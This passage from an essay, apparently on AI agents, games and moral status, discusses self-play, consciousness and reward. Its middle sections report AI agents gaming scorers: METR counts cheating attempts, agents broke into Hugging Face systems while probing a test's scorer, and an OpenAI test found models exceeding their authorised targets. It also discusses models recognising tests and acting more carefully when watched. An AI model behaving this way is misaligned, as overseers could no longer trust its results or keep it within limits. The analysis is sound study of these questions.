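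The method would barely work if the language model started with random weights. Suppose such a model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of 50,000, and nine of these name squares on an empty board. About one answer in 5,600 would be a legal first move. If the answer also needed a particular bracket on each side, about one in 14 trillion would qualify. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its filter removed illegal moves.

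The head start also makes the improvement in mathematics hard to interpret. Playing poker might have taught the model a new way of reasoning, such as working through cases. Or the model might have learned this from textbooks but done it only occasionally until self-play rewarded it. Researchers could test this by letting the original model attempt each mathematics problem many times. If it sometimes finds the right method, self-play probably made an existing ability more reliable. Similarly, if a model explains after self-play that it is trying to get three in a row, it didn't learn this from self-play, because it could have said so before the first game.

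### Aiming at the score

Language models can also go wrong differently from earlier game agents, because they usually have a description of the task and may still collect credit in a way its author plainly didn't intend. The agent that drove a boat in circles in the CoastRunners lagoon was given no information that people wanted it to finish the race.

This happens often enough to affect measurements. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, vary greatly depending on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds honestly in four of ten attempts, succeeds by cheating in another four, and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure,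 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if one leaves those attempts out.

In July, during a security test, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

An agent that investigates its scorer could be described as understanding the task too well or as disregarding it. Like a player in ARC-AGI-3, it is trying to discover what counts as success. The ARC-AGI-3 player doesn't know this and has to learn it by trying things, and ARC Prize treats doing so efficiently as a mark of intelligence. The ability may be much the same in both cases, and the agent's behavior in the security test may be a fault only because its methods went beyond the limits of the task.

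The agents' behaviour is therefore decent evidence that they represented the score as separate from the task they had been given. One of the three claims people make about reward is that the agent pursues it, and this behaviour fits that claim better than anything AlphaZero does. It doesn't quite establish the claim, because an agent could study how it is scored simply to learn what the people who set the task want.

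The agents could have disregarded the task's limits only if they represented them. Otherwise, they misunderstood the task. Experimenters could test this by showing a model the record of another agent's attempt and asking whether that agent stayed within the task. If the model identifies a violation that it also commits itself, it understood the limit but gave it too little weight. If it finds no violation, it more likely misunderstood what its users wanted.

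After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI attributes Astra's result to a better understanding of what users intend. The result would also fit a model that understood the limits no better but had learned to respect them, or one that stayed within them because it recognised that it was being tested. The test is OpenAI's own, and Live Science reports that the company later abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

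### When a model says it is being tested

Language models sometimes write that they are probably in a test, for at least three possible reasons. The model may have detected something about its situation, such as an unrealistic company name. It may be repeating a hint in its instructions. Or it may be producing a remark that is common in texts about AI, regardless of its situation.

To judge whether a model can recognize a test, researchers need to know how often it says it is being tested when it isn't. Suppose it says so in 80% of tests and 60% of ordinary tasks, and that tests and ordinary tasks are equally common. The remark then raises the probability of a test only from 50% to 57%. If the model made the remark in just 5% of ordinary tasks, the probability would rise to 94%, and it would be reasonable to say that the model can tell the two apart.

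A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is also weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark of coloured grids, in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code, but Gemini wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in the benchmark's code. The foundation concluded that data from the benchmark were well represented in the model. Gemini didn't say that it was being tested, but its use of the code is better evidence of some kind of recognition than such a remark would have been. It may only have recognised a familiar format, without considering that it was being tested.

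To show that a model knows it is in a test, researchers would need to find that it can tell tests from ordinary work in unfamiliar cases and that this distinction affects its behavior. They could change the clues in a task while keeping the task the same, or intervene on the activations that differ between tests and ordinary work, as with the Sokoban agent's plans. If the model becomes more careful whenever the clues point to a test, it represents its activity as set apart from ordinary life, which is part of knowing that one is playing. Such a model might decline the command that completes any line of three because it suspects that experimenters are watching. It would then pass the test for Suits's lusory attitude without having that attitude, because it would be accepting the restriction for a reason unrelated to the game.

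## Whether understanding requires experience, and whether anything matters to the agent

The tests described so far examine what an agent does or what its network computes. An agent might pass all of them without experiencing anything, and some philosophers would then deny that it understood the game.

### Grasping as a conscious state

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, the philosopher David Bourget (2015) starts by distinguishing knowing a fact from grasping it. He learned at school that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but he grasped this better once he pictured a basketball next to an apple seed, even though he learned no new fact by doing so.

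The number game is a similar case. Suppose a woman who is quick at sums already plays it perfectly. Someone then shows her the magic square, and she now sees each threat as two marks in a line. She could already work out every winning number, but many people would say she grasps the game better now.

One explanation, which Bourget calls the inferential theory, is that people grasp something when they can draw the right conclusions from it. Grimm's account, based on what-if questions, is of this kind. Bourget raises several problems for it:

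- Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many. If the degree of grasp is the proportion of consequences someone can draw, it is zero for everybody.
- Drawing conclusions doesn't seem to be enough. Bourget knows the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres and can infer that the Sun would make a bad tennis ball, but he doesn't grasp how big it is.
- It doesn't seem to be necessary either. Someone looking at a shape grasps what shape it is, even if she can't infer anything interesting about it.
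- A smoker who has always known the risks gives up when a colleague gets lung cancer. It is natural to say that she stopped because she finally grasped the danger. If grasping the danger just meant being disposed to act on what she knew, that explanation would be circular.

Bourget concludes that to grasp something is to have a conscious experience with that content. He doesn't mean the "aha" feeling, which people can have without understanding anything. In a later chapter, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, he adds that a person grasps a thought more completely the more of its parts she experiences, or is disposed to experience when she needs to. Because dispositions count, people can grasp things on this view even while they are asleep.

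### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is what causes it and what it causes. They can say that the basketball helps because it gives the pupil a representation he can use, for instance to notice that a drawing in a book is badly out of scale. The woman who has seen the magic square can spot a fork at a glance. The problem of infinite consequences also looks solvable, because an examiner can choose a range of questions in advance and count the right answers.

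Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat experience as an optional further requirement for accounts that base understanding on internal models or abilities. They compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up measurements in a table and is right 83% of the time. The other uses Newton's law and is right only 76% of the time because it ignores air friction, yet it seems to understand more about falling. Its internal structure explains why, while experience does not readily explain the difference. Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience might be needed to build a representation without being part of the understanding. Perhaps only someone who has loved can form an accurate idea of love, but the understanding would then consist in having the idea.

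Bourget considers the objection that people say language models understand them, although hardly anyone thinks the models are conscious. He replies that this is the same kind of mistake people who know no biology make when they call whales fish. "Grasping", like "fish", is supposed to classify things by their deep nature, and he argues that language models resemble people only on the surface.

This argument is a good reason not to rely on how people talk, but it is less effective against evidence from inside a network. When researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plans, its behaviour changed, so the resemblance to planning isn't only superficial. Whether such an agent shares the deep nature of human understanding depends on whether that nature is experience, and the two sides disagree about that.

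Suppose an agent passes every behavioural and internal test but experiences nothing. A functionalist would say it understands the game. Bourget would say its thoughts are "empty", so it can represent a fork and act on it without grasping it. Both would expect the same moves and the same activations, so more tests of these kinds couldn't settle the disagreement. But Bourget allows that experiences may be identical to patterns of neural firing, or realised by them. If the relevant pattern could also occur in a computer, a game program might grasp things in his sense too.

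It seems better to use "grasp" for what the tests measure and to ask about experience separately. An agent that can work out the consequences of an unfamiliar move has a real ability, whether or not it feels anything. Experience matters more for whether anything can be good or bad for the agent.

### Tomasik's argument

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even simple reinforcement learners deserve a very small amount of moral consideration:

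1. Sentience, the capacity for experience, comes in degrees that depend on how many relevant operations a mind carries out and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement learning in computers is a simplified version of something animal brains do.
3. These operations affect an agent's welfare, unlike addition, which brains and computers also share.
4. Therefore present reinforcement learners matter slightly.

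The second step has good support. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine track the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, a quantity that many learning programs also compute.

Tomasik guesses that a fruit fly, which has 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more per learning update than a reinforcement learning program. He admits that he made up this ratio. Because a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

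Someone who thinks consciousness is either present or absent will reject the first step, since a simplified version of a conscious process might not be conscious at all. Tomasik answers that this person should still give the program a small chance of being conscious, and therefore a little moral weight. But the same reasoning applies to many other things, and Tomasik accepts that route-planning software, and even a protein folding to minimise its energy, might have some minuscule weight. The argument singles out game agents only with its third step, which requires that something in the agent, most obviously the reward, be good or bad for it.

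### Why a negative reward is not by itself a pain

If a reward of −1 hurt, a programmer could abolish the pain by changing the scores. Here is the familiar position, with X to move:

```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

The table gives the reward that each move leads to, with correct play afterwards, under three ways of scoring.

| Move | Win +1, draw 0, loss −1 | Win 1, draw 0.5, loss 0 | Win 0, draw −0.5, loss −1 |
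|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle right | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The moves rank in the same order in every column, so the best move is the same. This is also true when results are uncertain, because halving every reward and then adding or subtracting 0.5 changes every average in the same way. Training could still go differently unless the programmer also converted other settings, such as the factor that controls exploration in AlphaZero's search. Under the third scoring system, the agent never receives a positive reward, even when it wins every game.

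Tomasik makes the same point about tasks that give a reward at every step. If such a task never ends, and γ again discounts later rewards, the value of a situation is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent can choose between losing 1 point and losing half a point at every step. The two options are worth −10 and −5. If a programmer adds 2 to every reward, both values rise by 2/0.1 = 20, to 10 and 15. Both values are now positive, but the agent still prefers the second option by the same margin. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who observes that an injured robot whose rewards had been shifted like this would still yell for help.

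The sign of the rewards does matter if the agent can affect how long they continue. If each step gives a negative reward and stopping gives zero, the agent stops as soon as it can. If each step gives a positive reward, it carries on, which is why a bonus for every further move could make the noughts-and-crosses agent pass up a win. One could therefore call an experience bad if the agent would choose nothing over it. Tomasik isn't convinced, because pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and a simple agent has no concept of death.

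He finds it more plausible that a bad experience is one the agent tries to escape and to avoid in future. Even this can be unclear, because a program that balances a pole would behave the same way whether it was seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

### Prediction error as an alternative

The prediction error may be a better candidate for something good or bad in the agent:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

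This prediction error has the same form as the error in Q-learning, but uses the values of situations instead of moves. Once the value estimates have adjusted to the added constant, the prediction error is the same as before, because the first two terms together rise by c + γc/(1 − γ), which equals c/(1 − γ), and the subtracted term rises by the same amount.

Shifting the rewards therefore doesn't change what a prediction error of zero means. The error is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. If X's value estimate is 0.1 and X wins, the error is 0.9. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the estimate would be 0.55 and the error 0.45, which is half as large but still positive.

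However, prediction error measures surprise, and pain can hurt even when people fully expect it. An agent that loses every game to a much stronger opponent learns to predict a loss (−1), so its prediction error falls to zero while it keeps losing. Tomasik also distinguishes learning from liking. After training, an animal's dopamine rises when it notices a signal that food is coming, not when it eats, but most of the pleasure seems to come from eating. He therefore connects pleasure with the reward, even though the reward's zero point is arbitrary.

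It is also hard to identify anything in AlphaZero that the reward could be good or bad for. The network never receives the reward as an input, and its weights stay fixed during a match, so losing the match does not change it. The recurrent network in the lever example does receive its past rewards.

Tomasik notes that it isn't always clear which parts of a program are the agent and which are its environment. If AlphaZero's training code were counted as part of the agent, the result of a game would affect the agent. But in self-play that larger agent would play both sides, so it would both win and lose every decisive game.

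### Indicators of consciousness

Another approach is to first estimate how likely a system is to be conscious. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derive indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness and use them to adjust that probability. Learning from feedback to pursue goals is one of many indicators. Others come from global workspace theory, such as having specialised subsystems that share information through a workspace of limited capacity, as The Decoder explains in *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems*.

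Tomasik describes a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It broadcasts to the rest of its program whichever reading departs most from its usual level of reward. The robot roughly fits global workspace theory, but most people would deny that anything so simple was conscious, which is a good reason to use many indicators.

AlphaZero's network and search together arguably pursue goals based on feedback. But the network processes each position in a single pass, which counts against it on theories of consciousness that require activity to loop back to earlier stages. The Sokoban agents come closer to meeting that requirement because their networks run the same layers repeatedly. Neither system has an obvious workspace. On this approach, the Sokoban agents may be slightly more likely than AlphaZero to be conscious, even though AlphaZero plays a much harder game.

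The 2023 version of this work assumed computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, according to Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here's How We Can Tell*. The latest version asks what would follow if various theories, including future ones, were true. The results are still only as reliable as the theories. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts don't know which AI systems are or will be conscious, and that society won't find out in time.

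### The biological objection

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. He connects experience with the way organisms regulate their bodies to stay alive. AlphaZero has no body to regulate and continues to exist whether it wins or loses. The imagined robot that interrupts a game to recharge its battery has a little more at stake, but it doesn't maintain and rebuild itself as an organism does.

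According to the essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth claims that AI can be conscious only if computational functionalism is true. The essay rejects this claim, as do Leonard Dung and David Reichert in their replies to Seth. Consciousness might depend on something a system's parts do other than computation, and a machine's parts might be able to do it too.

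Tomasik makes a more basic objection to biological theories, that pointing to the chemistry of brains doesn't explain why brains have experiences. A machine running the same algorithms as a brain would be just as puzzled about its own consciousness, yet according to these theories it would be unconscious. This is a fair criticism of someone who merely says that brains are special. It is weaker against Seth, who says which biological processes he thinks matter, though he still has to show that nothing else could do the same job. The dispute matters less for present self-play agents than for future machines, because present agents also lack much of what functionalists look for.

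### Whether moral status depends on knowing what one is doing

If an agent did have experiences, it wouldn't need to understand its situation for them to matter. A baby with stomach pains doesn't know what is wrong or what would help, and a dog with a broken leg may not know how it was hurt, but we have good reason to help both. Tomasik adds that we don't dismiss the suffering of toddlers or of adults who cannot speak. He also cites a survey of German doctors about midazolam, a sedative that stops memories from forming. Sedated patients moaned and sometimes screamed during examinations, and most remembered nothing afterwards. Their pain presumably mattered at the time, although they could not report it later.

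It is less clear whether understanding without experience would be enough. The philosopher Steve Torrance, whom Tomasik cites, suggests that people might value an AI system for its intelligence and autonomy even if it weren't sentient. Tomasik finds it plausible that things can go better or worse for any agent with goals, including a video game character that follows fixed rules and fails at what it was trying to do. On that view, AlphaZero might have a slight interest in winning without feeling anything. But if it feels nothing, it is hard to see why frustrating that interest would be wrong for AlphaZero's sake.

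Knowing what one is doing affects what can be good or bad for someone. A six-year-old can be disappointed by losing at noughts and crosses because she knows she was trying to win, but a baby can't. Her father may be pleased to lose because he wanted her to win. An agent that had experiences but didn't understand its task couldn't be disappointed by a defeat in the way she is. Losing could still be bad for it if defeats caused some simpler unpleasant feeling, just as hunger is unpleasant for a baby who doesn't know what food is.
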